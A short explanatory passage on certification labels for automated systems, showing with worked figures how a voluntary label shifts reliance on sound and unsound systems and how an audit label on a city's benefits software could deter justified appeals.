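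Even with the careful label, people rely on slightly more unsound systems than before, 43 instead of 40, because they still trust unlabelled systems as much as they used to. If they treated a missing label as a warning and relied on only 20% of unlabelled systems, they would rely on 25 unsound systems, while the number of sound systems they rely on would stay high at 65. A voluntary scheme makes it hard to treat a missing label as a warning, since a good supplier may not have applied.

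Claimants can't turn down the city's software, but a label could affect whether they appeal its decisions. A letter stating that independent experts have audited the software might persuade a parent to accept a wrong decision. If the audit was thorough, the label would spare many families a pointless appeal, but if nobody had tested the software on single parents, the label would discourage the people with the best grounds to object. The city might then read the fall in appeals as a sign that the public trusted the software.
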